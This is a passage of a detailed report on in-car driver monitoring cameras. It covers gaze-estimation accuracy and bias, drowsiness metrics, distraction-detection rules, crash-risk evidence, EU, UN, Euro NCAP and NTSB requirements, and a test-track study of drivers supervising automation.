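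Turning the head can hide one eye or move the face partly out of the picture. A single camera also becomes less accurate when drivers move only their eyes, according to *A Driver Gaze Estimation Method Based on Deep Learning*. Some researchers have added a second camera to address both problems. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy differed by no more than 1° between head positions. They had trained their networks on people turning their heads towards mirrors and screens, which may explain why head turns had so little effect.

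The software also works better for some faces than for others. Akgül and colleagues tested five gaze-estimation networks on Gaze360, a public collection of pictures. All five had errors 0.8° to 1.5° larger for people the researchers classed as Afro-American than for those they classed as Caucasian. About 60% of the pictures were of Caucasian people and under 7% of Afro-American people.

The researchers then tested the same networks on a different collection without retraining them. Average errors rose to at least 16°, and one network's gap between the two groups reached 4.4°. Another network did worse for Caucasian people, but its errors of around 40° made it useless for either group. Giving under-represented groups more weight in training did not reliably close the gaps.

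A 1.5° difference moves the gaze point only 1.6 cm on a dashboard, which rarely changes the zone, but a 4.4° difference moves it 4.6 cm and could cause more false warnings and log errors for some drivers. The researchers did not test pictures from cars, so their results don't show how large the gap is in a production system.

### Eyelids, fatigue and alcohol

The same camera can look for drowsiness, but it needs a different measurement. The usual one is PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure. It is the share of a period, often one minute or longer, in which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil:

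PERCLOS = time with eyes at least 80% closed / total time × 100%

The software first measures how open the eye is in each frame. One measure is the eye aspect ratio, the height of the visible eye divided by its width. An eye 30 mm wide and 10 mm high has a ratio of 0.33, which falls to 0.07 when the lids are 2 mm apart. The review *Smart Driver Monitoring Robotic System to Enhance Road Safety* (2024) describes a warning system that uses both PERCLOS and this ratio. Other systems analyze the whole face, but *Real-Time Sleepiness Detection for Driver State Monitoring System* (2025) uses eye closure alone to reduce computing.

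Suppose a driver blinks 15 times in a minute and each blink closes the eyes past the 80% mark for 0.1 seconds. That adds up to 1.5 seconds, or a PERCLOS of 2.5%. If the driver also closes their eyes slowly four times for 1.5 seconds each, the total rises to 7.5 seconds and PERCLOS to 12.5%. The slow closures account for 6 of those 7.5 seconds, and they are typical of someone who is falling asleep.

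Distraction and drowsiness can look different. A driver reading a text message may have open eyes, while a sleepy driver may face the road between long eye closures. PERCLOS also builds up too slowly to catch a two-second glance at a screen. Gaze direction can affect PERCLOS too, because people lower their eyelids when they look down, so a driver reading the instruments may seem to be dozing off.

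Alcohol impairment is even harder to detect. Alcohol can slow eye movements and make the eyelids droop, but so can tiredness and some medicines. The law usually defines drunk driving by the amount of alcohol in the blood, which a camera cannot measure. Software would therefore have to learn a pattern that separates the effects of alcohol from those of other causes and from normal differences between people. The Mach-E's camera system does not do this, so it could not have recognised that alcohol had impaired the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash.

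### The cameras in GM, Ford and Tesla cars

GM, Ford and Tesla all use a camera inside the cabin, but they put it in different places and say it detects different things.

| System | Position of the camera | Infrared light | What the maker says it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Super Cruise | Top of the steering column | Yes | Where the driver is looking, from head position in the original 2017 version |
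| Ford BlueCruise, 2022 Mach-E | Top of the steering column | Yes | Distraction, from gaze and head position |
| Tesla | Above the rear-view mirror | Yes, in cars with Advanced Driver Distraction Warning | Driver inattentiveness or distraction |

Ford has described its camera as infrared, and a picture of the driver in the San Antonio crash supports this. The camera took it at 9:48 pm, and it was clear enough for investigators to see his glasses and the state of each eye.

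A camera on the steering column has a fairly direct view of the face and can film the eyes from below, even when the driver looks down, but the driver's hands or the wheel can block its view. Tesla puts its camera above the mirror, which avoids the wheel. From there the camera films the driver from above and to one side, so the brim of a cap or lowered eyelids are more likely to hide the pupils. Researchers have found that accuracy varies with the camera's position, so results from one car may not apply to another.

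In *Cabin Camera*, a page of the Model S manual, Tesla claims that its camera can determine "driver inattentiveness". This goes beyond what any camera measures. On its page about distraction warnings, Tesla more carefully refers to drivers who "appear to be distracted".

### A direction is not an object

Even a perfect gaze estimate would give only the direction in which the driver is looking. A crack in the windshield, a car 20 metres ahead and a bridge beyond it can all lie along the same line, and the driver-facing camera doesn't film any of them.

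A small error in the measured gaze angle matters much more on the road than on the windshield because the road is farther away. At 50 metres, an error of 4.1° shifts the gaze point by 3.6 metres, about the width of a motorway lane. The Mach-E's software could therefore place a driver's gaze correctly on the windshield but fail to distinguish a glance at a stopped car ahead from a glance at a truck in the next lane.

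To identify the object the driver is looking at, the car needs a second camera that films the road. Cao and colleagues built a system that divides the view ahead into objects and regions, such as cars, pedestrians, road and sky. After calibration, it maps the driver's gaze onto the picture and chooses the most likely target. In the laboratory, it was right 96% of the time. On recordings of real driving, it was right for 80% of the objects that mattered to the task and 86% of glances at the road, even though the researchers had calibrated it separately for each recording. The drivers in those recordings wore eye-tracking glasses, so the reference answers may contain errors like those that Engel and Flohr measured.

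The system chooses the target partly from geometry and partly by giving more weight to the kinds of object that drivers usually look at, such as vehicles and pedestrians. Some evidence supports this weighting. In an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues, cited by Cao and colleagues, drivers were far more likely to look within 2° of road users who were relevant to them than of those who were not. The weighting probably improves the average result, but crash investigators often need to know whether a particular driver looked at the hazard. The weighting could cause the software to record a glance at a stopped car when the driver was looking at the empty road beside it.

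## How are glances turned into a verdict of attentive or distracted?

Once the software has assigned the driver's gaze to a zone, it applies a rule to decide whether the driver has looked away for too long. Four rules are common: a timer for the current glance, a running total over several glances, a buffer that drains and refills, and the share of time spent looking at the middle of the road. The same driver can be classed as attentive under one rule and distracted under another.

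### A timer for each glance

The simplest rule is a distraction timer that measures only the current glance. If t is the time on the timer and Δt is the time between two frames:

t = t + Δt while the driver looks away

t = 0 as soon as the driver looks at the road

The car warns the driver when a single look away from the road reaches a time limit. With a limit of 2 seconds, it warns someone who reads a phone for 3 seconds without looking up, but not someone who quickly checks a mirror. A longer look at a mirror triggers a needless warning unless the software treats mirrors differently from screens.

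The timer does not account for earlier glances. A driver could repeatedly look at a screen for 1.9 seconds and then at the road for a tenth of a second, spending 95% of the time looking away without reaching the limit. The NTSB found this weakness in Ford's BlueCruise, where brief glances at the road reset the timer.

When people alternate between the road and another task, they typically keep each glance away under 1.5 seconds, according to *Distraction Detection and Mitigation Through Driver Feedback* (Lee, Moeckli and colleagues, 2013). A two-second timer would miss most of those glances, however many there were, even if the driver wasn't trying to cheat the system.

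### A running total

Another rule adds up the time spent looking away over several glances. Lee and colleagues tested a version that looks back over the last six seconds:

A = total time looking away in the last 6 seconds

The driver counts as distracted when A exceeds 2 seconds. A brief look at the road no longer cancels the earlier time spent looking away, so the rule detects repeated short glances as well as single long ones.

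In this basic form, the rule treats a glance at a mirror the same as a glance at a phone, which is its main weakness. A driver who checks two mirrors and the speedometer for 0.8 seconds each within six seconds reaches a total of 2.4 seconds and gets a warning, even though these checks are part of careful driving. The rule also counts only the last six seconds, so someone who looks away for one second in every three never exceeds the limit, even after an hour.

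### The AttenD buffer

AttenD, an algorithm from the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, treats attention as a supply that runs down and builds up again. Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher, in *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*, describe a buffer, B, that holds at most two seconds:

B = B − Δt while the driver looks away, down to 0

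B = B + Δt while the driver looks at the road, up to 2 seconds

The driver counts as distracted when the buffer, B, reaches zero. The buffer starts to refill 0.1 seconds after a glance away ends, because the driver needs time to refocus their eyes and return their attention to the traffic.

Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at the centre screen for one second and then back at the road for half a second. The first glance lowers the buffer from 2 to 1. The half-second return raises it only to 1.4 because of the delay. After the second glance and return, the buffer is at 0.8, so it runs out 0.8 seconds into the third glance.

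AttenD gives drivers more time to look at mirrors and the speedometer. The buffer starts to drain only after the driver has looked at one of them for a full second, and a three-second look empties a full buffer. AttenD counts everything visible through the windows within 45° of straight ahead as "the road". Even when the buffer is empty, the car gives a warning only above 50 km/h (31 mph), and only if the driver is not braking, signalling or steering sharply. These conditions avoid many needless warnings during turns and lane changes, but they also mean that a driver reading a phone in slow traffic gets no warning.

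The buffer can also fail to detect distraction. A driver who alternates between looking away for one second and looking back for 1.1 seconds refills it every time, and can spend almost half the journey looking away.

### The share of time on the road centre

Percent road centre, or PRC, measures how much of the driver's gaze falls on the middle of the road:

PRC = gaze points in the road centre / all gaze points × 100%

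The road centre is a circle around the direction in which the driver looks most often, with a radius of 8° or 10°. A constant eye tracker offset, like the one Engel and Flohr found in theirs, has little effect on the measure because it moves the circle and the gaze points together. But if the software recalculated the centre while the driver was mostly watching a phone, the circle could end up on the phone.

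Trent Victor, who introduced the measure, proposed warning the driver when PRC fell below 58% over a minute. Attentive drivers in his on-road research averaged 70 to 80%. A few mirror checks hardly change a one-minute average, so they rarely trigger a needless warning, but the average is also slow to reflect a long glance away. If a driver with a PRC of 75% stares at a phone for ten seconds, PRC falls only to about 63%, and at 60 mph the car has travelled 880 feet. Victor therefore combined PRC with a limit on single glances.

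He also proposed an upper limit of 92% PRC, above which the driver would be judged lost in thought, because people doing a demanding mental task tend to stare straight ahead. But Kircher and colleagues cite a simulator study in which normal driving produced values above 90%, so this limit could easily flag drivers who are just watching an uneventful road.

### The same timing, two different drivers

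The table applies each rule to two drivers with a history of normal, attentive driving. One keeps reading a screen in one-second glances, looking back at the road for half a second between glances. The other checks mirrors three times before a lane change, with the same timing. The running total counts mirror glances as looking away.

| Rule | Driver reading a screen | Driver checking mirrors |
|---|---|---|
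| Timer with a 2-second limit | No warning | No warning |
| More than 2 seconds away in any 6 | Warning after 3 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| AttenD | Warning after 3.8 seconds | No warning |
| PRC below 58% over a minute | Warning after about 24 seconds | No warning |

AttenD does best at judging from glances whether a driver is attentive or distracted, but only if the camera can distinguish glances at a mirror from glances at a screen. Cheng and colleagues found that glances at the rear-view mirror are hard to classify.

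None of the four rules would flag a driver who looked at a screen for one second in every three. Whether they should flag such a driver depends on how dangerous these short glances are.

### Where the two-second limit comes from

The evidence for the two-second limit comes mainly from naturalistic driving studies, which use cameras and sensors in people's cars to record ordinary trips. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) used recordings from 100 cars in and around Washington, DC. According to Ergoweb, an ergonomics website, the recordings covered over 241 drivers and about two million miles, and one later analysis used 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from them.

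Klauer and colleagues compared the moments around crashes and near-crashes with 20,000 randomly chosen six-second stretches of normal driving, and coded the drivers' glances in 5,000 of those stretches. They expressed the difference as an odds ratio:

OR = (events with long glances / events without) / (normal stretches with long glances / normal stretches without)

If drivers looked away for more than two seconds in 40 of 100 crashes and 25 of 100 stretches of normal driving, the odds ratio would be (40/60) / (25/75) = 2. A value of 1 would mean no link between these long glances and crashes.

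In real driving data, looking away for a total of more than two seconds at least doubled the odds of a crash or near-crash, while shorter totals did not raise them significantly. Driving-related glances away from the road ahead, such as mirror checks, had an odds ratio of 0.45, meaning they were more common in normal driving than before crashes. This is a good reason not to treat a mirror check like a glance at a phone, although it doesn't prove that mirror checks prevent crashes, since drivers who check their mirrors tend to be alert anyway.

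The two seconds were a total over several glances, so the study supports the running total more directly than it does a timer that resets.

The National Academies' later *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) found much the same in different recordings, though it covered only rear-end crashes and near-crashes. It matched each event with a similar stretch of normal driving and reported an odds ratio of 2.1 (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6) for looking away for more than two of the six seconds. The equivalent figure from the 100 cars was 1.6 (1.3 to 2.0), so the intervals overlap.

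But the newer study also undermines the idea that glances under two seconds are safe, since most of its crashes involved glances shorter than that. The drivers typically looked away just before the gap to the car in front began to close, and did not look back until it was too late to avoid a collision. Long glances are riskier but rare, which is why many crashes come from short, badly timed glances.

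The timing of glances away from the road had a large effect on crash risk. The danger usually began when the car in front braked. Drivers who looked away throughout the second before and the second after the danger began had 9.3 times the odds of crashing, compared with drivers who watched the road throughout. Looking away between five and three seconds before it began had no significant effect on crashes. The sample contained few crashes, so the exact size of these effects is very uncertain.

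The best predictor in the National Academies study combined how much the driver looked away shortly before the crash or closest approach, the average length of the glances, and an estimate of the driver's uncertainty about the situation. This is useful for explaining crashes but hard to turn into a warning, because the researchers worked back from a known crash time, whereas software in a moving car would have to issue the warning without advance notice that the car ahead will brake.

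A two-second limit is therefore a practical compromise, not a boundary between safe and dangerous glances. A literature review for the European Commission recommended further research to validate the limit on total time with eyes off the road. Both sets of recordings also come mainly from people who were steering and braking themselves. In a Level 2 car, the same glance may be less dangerous when the automation brakes for the car ahead, and more dangerous when it fails to react to a stopped car.

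### Missed distraction and needless alerts

Every rule has a threshold, and making it stricter catches more distracted drivers but also warns more attentive ones.

Lee and colleagues measured this trade-off in a motion-based simulator. Thirty-two people drove home at night through a city, along a freeway and down a rural road. At set points, they had to turn towards the back seat and follow a bug on a touchscreen, find a target among arrows on a display beside the wheel, or use a spoken menu to check a flight. Lee's team compared how well four algorithms separated these periods from normal driving. The algorithms included the six-second total, AttenD and a modified version of Victor's, which combined PRC with single long glances and extra sensors in the seat.

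All four algorithms detected the bug task well because the driver had to turn all the way around. The arrows task showed clearer differences between them. Victor's algorithm did best, while AttenD caught most of the distraction but also raised many false alarms. According to the summary in NHTSA's *Distraction Detection Algorithm Evaluation* (2013), AttenD's false-positive rate never fell below 0.4, meaning that it classed at least 40% of undistracted cases as distracted.

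A false-positive rate of 0.4 can produce more needless warnings than correct ones, because drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose the software classifies 1,000 short stretches of driving and the driver is distracted in 100 of them. If it detects 90% of the distracted stretches, it gives 90 correct warnings and 360 needless ones. A stricter test for distraction might cut the false-positive rate to 0.05 but detect only 60% of the distracted stretches. The software would then give 60 correct warnings and 45 needless ones, and miss 40 distracted stretches.

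Drivers who get four false warnings for every correct one will probably start to ignore them or switch the system off. Lee and colleagues suggest that false alarms may annoy drivers less in a report after the trip. A carmaker could therefore set different thresholds for chimes and records, and a trip without warnings might then still include logged distraction.

AttenD looked more useful in a small field study by Kircher and colleagues. Seven people drove a Saab for an average of 4,350 km each, and the system registered an average of 564 warnings per driver, about one every 8 km. PRC was around 70% when AttenD classed the driver as fully attentive, and had already dropped to about 40% ten seconds before a warning. The two measures clearly respond to similar behaviour, but they use the same gaze data, so their agreement doesn't show that either identifies distraction correctly. The researchers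 acknowledged that there is no generally accepted way to establish whether a driver is distracted.

### How much attention does the traffic need?

All four rules apply much the same standard on an empty motorway as at a busy junction. Kircher and Ahlström objected to this in *Minimum Required Attention*. They argued that existing definitions of inattention either were too strict or suffered from hindsight bias, counting drivers as inattentive because something had gone wrong.

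Under the minimum required attention theory, a driver is attentive as long as they gather the minimum information that the situation requires. Reading a road sign, or even a text message, does not make a driver inattentive if they still see everything they need to in time. But a driver who joins a motorway while staring at the road ahead, without checking the traffic alongside, is inattentive despite a percent road centre (PRC) score of 100%.

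*Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* describes an algorithm that Ahlström and colleagues based on the theory. It has a separate buffer for each place the driver needs to check, such as the windshield, the side windows, the mirrors and the instruments, rather than one buffer for everything. Each buffer fills while the driver looks at its target and drains otherwise. On a slip road, the driver needs to check the mirrors and sides more often, so their buffers can drain faster. At low speed, the speedometer's buffer can drain more slowly. If any buffer runs out, the algorithm classifies the driver as inattentive.

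This describes good driving much better than a single timer does, but it requires the software to know the road layout and identify the exact zone the driver is looking at. *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), a paper from Seeing Machines, which supplies driver-monitoring technology, notes that long looks at the rear-view mirrors seem to carry a lower crash risk, but that cameras have difficulty distinguishing driving-related zones from others.

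Miller, Herbers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness through Driver Monitoring*, found the same problem in cars with infrared cameras on the steering column. They checked over 600,000 frames by hand. The cameras were fairly reliable when drivers looked forward, but less reliable at telling glances at a mirror or the instruments from glances at something unrelated to driving. The usual causes of large errors included the steering wheel blocking the camera during a turn and the driver's arms or hands getting in the way.

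The same researchers tested whether adding a little context helps. Their first algorithm weighted each zone, so that three seconds on the rear-view mirror counted as only one second of inattention. It still made far more errors below 25 mph than at higher speeds, because drivers look around more at junctions and in traffic. Results improved when they made the algorithm ignore glances made below 5 mph and count looks away more heavily as speed rose. They found the best version by trying 20,000 random combinations of settings. It recognised seriously distracted drivers well but still classed some attentive ones as moderately or very distracted.

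Miller and colleagues also trained neural networks, some of which used speed, steering and pedal positions as well as gaze. One recognised almost 60% of the very distracted drivers, but it also wrongly classified about 30% of the slightly distracted or undistracted drivers as very distracted. None of the networks, including those with the extra inputs, beat even the first weighted algorithm overall, probably because the researchers had too few examples to train them on.

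These results support taking speed into account, but they only measure how closely the algorithms matched the ratings of two researchers, who watched ten-second clips and judged how distracted each driver looked. The researchers agreed on 91% of the clips in a trial set. Their ratings rose with the time drivers spent looking away from the road, so an algorithm could match them well without being any better at predicting crashes.

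## What do regulators and safety testers require?

EU rules now limit carmakers' choice of when to warn a distracted driver. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) has required a distraction warning in new models since July 2024 and in every new car, van, lorry and bus sold in the EU since 7 July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement, although the NTSB has been asking for one since 2020.

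### The EU's distraction warning

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) require the car to warn the driver when a single glance away from the road lasts 3.5 seconds at speeds of 50 km/h (31 mph) or more, or 6 seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car covers 126 metres in 3.5 seconds. The carmaker may add up to 1.5 seconds when conditions in or around the car make the driver's gaze harder to measure.

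The timer has to cover only looks at a region more than 30° below the driver's eye level, leaving out the windscreen, the windows and a 10° margin around them. A phone in the driver's lap falls inside this region. The mirrors fall outside it, so drivers who check them do not get needless warnings, but so does a phone held up in front of the windscreen. Part of the centre screen may fall outside too. If the screen is 65 cm in front of the driver's eyes, the region begins this far below eye level:

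65 cm × tan 30° = 38 cm

A driver could therefore read the top of a tall or high-mounted screen without starting the timer.

The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Carmakers may make it stronger if the driver keeps looking away, but the car does not have to slow down. Drivers can switch the warning off, though it comes back on the next time they start the car.

The EU sets no limit on accumulated distraction. The software must ignore interruptions of a few hundredths of a second, which may be only a flick of the eyes or an error in the image, but a longer look up can restart the timer. The NTSB found that in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver never looked at the centre screen for more than 1.6 seconds at a time, so the EU's limit would not have triggered a warning in those seconds.

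A carmaker may also switch off the distraction warning while a Level 2 system is steering, if that system has "an appropriate driver monitoring system" of its own. The carmaker then does not have to apply the 3.5-second limit to the driver, although the NTSB describes the EU's requirement as applying in partial automation as well as manual driving.

Other countries can now adopt a rule similar to the EU's. In March 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted Regulation 183, which it based on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

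### UN Regulation 171 and hands-free driving

A UN regulation specifically for Level 2 cars took effect in September 2024. According to the introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn a driver who is not engaged, and bring itself to a stop if the driver does not respond. The EU's distraction warning does not stop the car.

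UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement", such as daydreaming. The regulation's definition reflects this limit, counting a driver as disengaged when the system determines that they are currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. So a daydreaming driver whom the system classifies as attentive is not disengaged under the regulation.

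Regulators have been amending the regulation to allow more hands-free driving. One draft supplement, described by GlobalAutoRegs, changed the criteria for visual engagement and the rules on when a car on a "highway-like" road need not ask drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. A larger package, the 02 series of amendments, would let the car start manoeuvres itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and also on roads other than highways, but would require stronger driver monitoring. In January 2026 a UN working party sent this package to the World Forum for a vote in June.

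GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the discussion. Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring Level 2 too close to full automation. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that they added new uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This explains why there were further amendments, but it is not evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. China was still developing its own national standard for these systems at the time.

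### The Euro NCAP and IIHS ratings

Euro NCAP, which tests new cars and rates them out of five stars, is stricter than the EU about where drivers look. Its rating is voluntary, so it cannot keep a car off the market (European Transport Safety Council, *Euro NCAP*, 2026). But a car needs a good driver-monitoring system to get five stars.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) counts a single look away as a long distraction after a limit that the carmaker sets between three and four seconds. The test covers looks toward the side windows, the mirrors and the passenger's face, as well as screens and footwells. Driver monitoring is worth 25 points, 15 for distraction and 10 for problems such as drowsiness, sleep and drunkenness.

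Repeated short glances away from the road count as distraction once they add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, although carmakers may propose another method. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so he would probably have exceeded this limit. Another warning might not have helped, since he had already received two for longer glances in that time.

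How well this rule works depends on how easily the driver can reset the counter. Someone who looks at a screen for one second in every three accumulates 10 seconds of looking away in half a minute. But in the October 2025 version of the protocol, according to the NTSB, a two-second look at the road reset the counter, so this driver would never have received a warning. The July 2026 version lets the carmaker declare its own reset time and requires the test driver's looks at the road to be shorter than that.

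Euro NCAP also awards carmakers points for detecting phone use. The harder phone test includes a phone on the upper left or right of the steering wheel, and one held in front of the windscreen but away from the centre of the driver's view. The NTSB cited Euro NCAP's phone test as a stricter standard than Ford's system met in the Philadelphia crash, where the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the wheel. A system might pass the test but miss a phone held directly in line with the road.

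For most kinds of distraction, half the points are for warnings. The other half are mainly for cars whose collision warning or automatic braking reacts at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking away. At 80 km/h, this gains 4.4 metres. For long looks at a mirror or the instruments, all the points are for this kind of adjustment. This is a sensible answer to the mirror problem, because the car can allow for a slow reaction without warning a careful driver.

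Euro NCAP grades Level 2 systems separately, from "Entry" to "Very Good". Under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car cannot make up for poor driver engagement with better steering. A system that scores 85 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets a combined score of 60. Systems that rely only on steering torque get no points for detecting hands, which fits the NTSB's view of that signal. Carmakers can earn a bonus by locking drivers out of Level 2 for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes.

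The same Euro NCAP protocol lets carmakers wait longer before warning a Level 2 driver who looks away. A limit of three seconds in manual driving can become 4.5 seconds when the automation is steering, as long as the manual limit still applies in at least one demanding situation, such as complex traffic.

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published a protocol for rating Level 2 safeguards in March 2024. According to the NTSB, IIHS testers check how accurately the car tracks the driver's eyes and head, and whether it detects a driver holding a rectangular object in place of a phone. They also try to defeat the monitoring, for example by attaching a weight to the steering wheel. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, has its own ratings, and the two organisations have rated some of the same vehicles differently.

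| Rule or rating | What the car checks | Time limit | Response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | Looks down, away from the road | 3.5 s from 50 km/h, 6 s from 20 km/h | Visual warning with sound or vibration | Yes |
| UN Regulation 171 | Hands, eyes or both | Set in its technical clauses | Warnings, then a stop | Yes, where countries apply it |
| Euro NCAP, long distraction | Gaze | 3 to 4 s | Warning, earlier emergency reaction, or both | No |
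| Euro NCAP, repeated glances | Gaze, including looks at a phone | 10 s in 30 s | Same as for long distraction | No |
| Euro NCAP, Level 2 grade | Gaze, and hands by more than torque alone | Up to 1.5 times the manual limit for a long look | Warning, change to the cruise control or steering, or both | No |
| IIHS safeguard rating | Eyes, head, objects in the hand and attempts to fool the car | Set in its protocol | None required, but it affects the rating | No |
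| US federal law | No standard | None | None | – |

### Six years of recommendations in the United States

After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB made two recommendations to NHTSA in 2020. H-20-3 was to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, and H-20-4 was to require all new Level 2 cars to meet those standards.

In its reply that June, NHTSA (2020) said two SAE committees were looking at driver monitoring and it had a representative working with them. It said it would continue its own research and consider what to do once the research was complete. The NTSB accepted this in 2021 and left both recommendations open.

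NHTSA next requested comments on its own new-car ratings in 2022, with a roadmap that listed driver monitoring among emerging technologies for the next five to ten years. The NTSB objected that such systems were "far from novel" and already in many cars. In July 2025, NHTSA told NTSB investigators that SAE had shown little interest in developing standards, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write them alone. NHTSA presented the first results of some of its research at a public meeting that November.

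In March 2026 the NTSB closed both recommendations and replaced them with H-26-4, which asks NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 passenger cars. The systems must be able to minimise disengagement, complacency and misuse. At the least, they must:

- warn drivers about short glances that add up over a prolonged period
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, such as a phone
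- give the first and later warnings, using more than one kind of signal, soon enough to keep looks away from the road short

The NTSB classed NHTSA's response to the earlier recommendations as acceptable because the agency was still doing research, although it had produced no standard in six years. It classed SAE's lack of response as unacceptable. In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to reply within 90 days. It also asked Ford to make the same three improvements in its new vehicles and asked the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems. None of these recommendations is binding.

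The NTSB argues for a mandate mainly because carmakers have adopted cameras without good rules for using them. Ford's cars had both a torque sensor and a camera, which the NTSB considered better than torque alone, but the cars waited five seconds before the first warning and did not add up short glances away from the road. European requirements show that better systems are feasible. The NTSB also took the conflicting ratings from IIHS and Consumer Reports as a sign that the industry needs an authoritative standard.

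In its 2020 letter, NHTSA objected to recommendation H-17-38, which asked for a way to verify that carmakers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so federal standards have to be objective and practicable. NHTSA argued that Level 2 systems differed too much, and changed too often through software updates, for a single test to cover all of them. It added that drivers must stay fully engaged anyway, and that it could still act against any system with a safety defect. It did not object to a driver-monitoring standard, which was a separate matter.

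The argument about differences between systems is much weaker for driver monitoring. In any car, however it steers, a tester can measure how long the warning takes to come after the driver looks at the glove box, and the EU already does this. Relying on defect investigations also lets a poor design stay on the road until evidence of harm builds up.

The need for an objective standard is a more serious difficulty. The NTSB did not say how many seconds of short glances are too many, or over what period, so NHTSA would have to set those limits. If they were too strict, attentive drivers would get many needless warnings.

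### How a car passes the test

The approval authority or its testing service needs only one test driver to check the EU's distraction warning. The driver must not wear glasses, a hat or a mask, or have facial hair except eyebrows, unless the carmaker agrees. The driver looks at up to 14 kinds of place, including their own lap and knees, the gear lever, the glove box and the infotainment display. Each place needs at least two trials, one at 20 to 35 km/h and one at 50 to 65 km/h.

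Before each trial, the software must have classified the driver as attentive for at least 15 seconds. The driver then stares at the chosen point until the car gives a warning, or until 3 seconds after the warning was due. The car fails the trial if it gives no warning within 4 seconds at the higher speed or 6.5 seconds at the lower one. These limits include half a second for measurement error.

A miss leads to as many as two retests. The car fails the whole test if it misses both retests at any point, so it has to miss the same point three times in a row to fail. If it misses each look with probability p, and misses are independent, the chance of passing all 28 trials is:

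P = (1 − p³)²⁸

If misses were independent, a car that misses one look in ten would pass 97% of the time, and one that misses one in five would pass 80% of the time. Real errors are often not independent. A car that can never detect a look at the glove box will fail, so the test is good at finding permanent blind spots but poor at finding occasional misses.

Besides this spot check, the carmaker must submit results from repeated tests with human drivers, which it designs and runs itself. It must also show that the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population.

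Euro NCAP also starts with the carmaker's evidence, which must cover drivers aged from 16–18 to 80, all skin tones and eyelid openings from 6 to 12 mm. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a laboratory then checks a sample of that evidence on a test track. For the warning tests, Euro NCAP randomly picks at least half of the places, other than mirrors and instruments, where the carmaker claims to detect a distracted driver looking. The test driver wears a randomly chosen accessory that partly covers the face. A head turn must take no more than 0.48 seconds, and a movement of the eyes alone no more than 0.16 seconds.

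The warning for a long distraction is allowed to differ from the declared time by up to 0.2 seconds, and the warning for repeated glances by up to 2 seconds. To earn the points for long or repeated glances, the car must pass at every tested location for that type of movement. If a car fails a test of its emergency reaction and the carmaker can justify another try, the car must pass two repeat tests.

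The track tests avoid some of the conditions that are hardest for cameras. The laboratory is not allowed to test in rain, or while driving towards or away from direct sun. If the driver wears very dark sunglasses, the system does not have to work at all, as long as it notifies the driver that it isn't working.

The EU's spot check also does not test for needless warnings. A car that chimed every few minutes at attentive drivers could pass, although the regulation requires carmakers to minimize such errors. Euro NCAP's testers drive each car on public roads and note irrelevant warnings, and the organization can withhold points if the problem is serious.

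Neither test shows whether warnings make ordinary drivers safer, because the test driver looks back at the road as instructed. Both tests also count looking at the road as attention, even if the driver is thinking about something else.

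## Can a driver watch the road and still fail to supervise?

A driver can look straight at a hazard and still not act. On a Swedish test track, 21 of 76 drivers hit an object in their lane, although nearly all of them were watching the road. Trent Victor and colleagues reported this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later used the videos to time each driver's reactions in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

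### The object in the lane

The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that seemed to drive itself, while someone in the back seat drove it with hidden controls. Researchers call this method Wizard of Oz. For 30 minutes the car followed another Volvo at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly.

The researchers had told everyone to supervise continuously and to steer or brake whenever necessary, and had given examples including potholes and objects in the lane. Sixteen participants received these instructions in writing, and the other 60 had classroom training.

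A test leader in the back seat watched each driver on video. If the driver looked away for too long or too often, the test leader triggered a message on the instrument panel, then a stronger one if the driver ignored it. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a message after five seconds with their hands off, and a sound as well after ten.

At the end of the half hour, the XC90 came over a crest and a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag, appeared 206 metres ahead, about 11 seconds away. The lead car soon blocked the driver's view of it, then suddenly changed lanes when the object was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The XC90 neither braked nor gave a warning. The table shows how many drivers crashed.

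| | Inflatable car | Garbage bag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Hands not required | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

Drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often (30%) as those who did not (26%), and they did not steer significantly earlier. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

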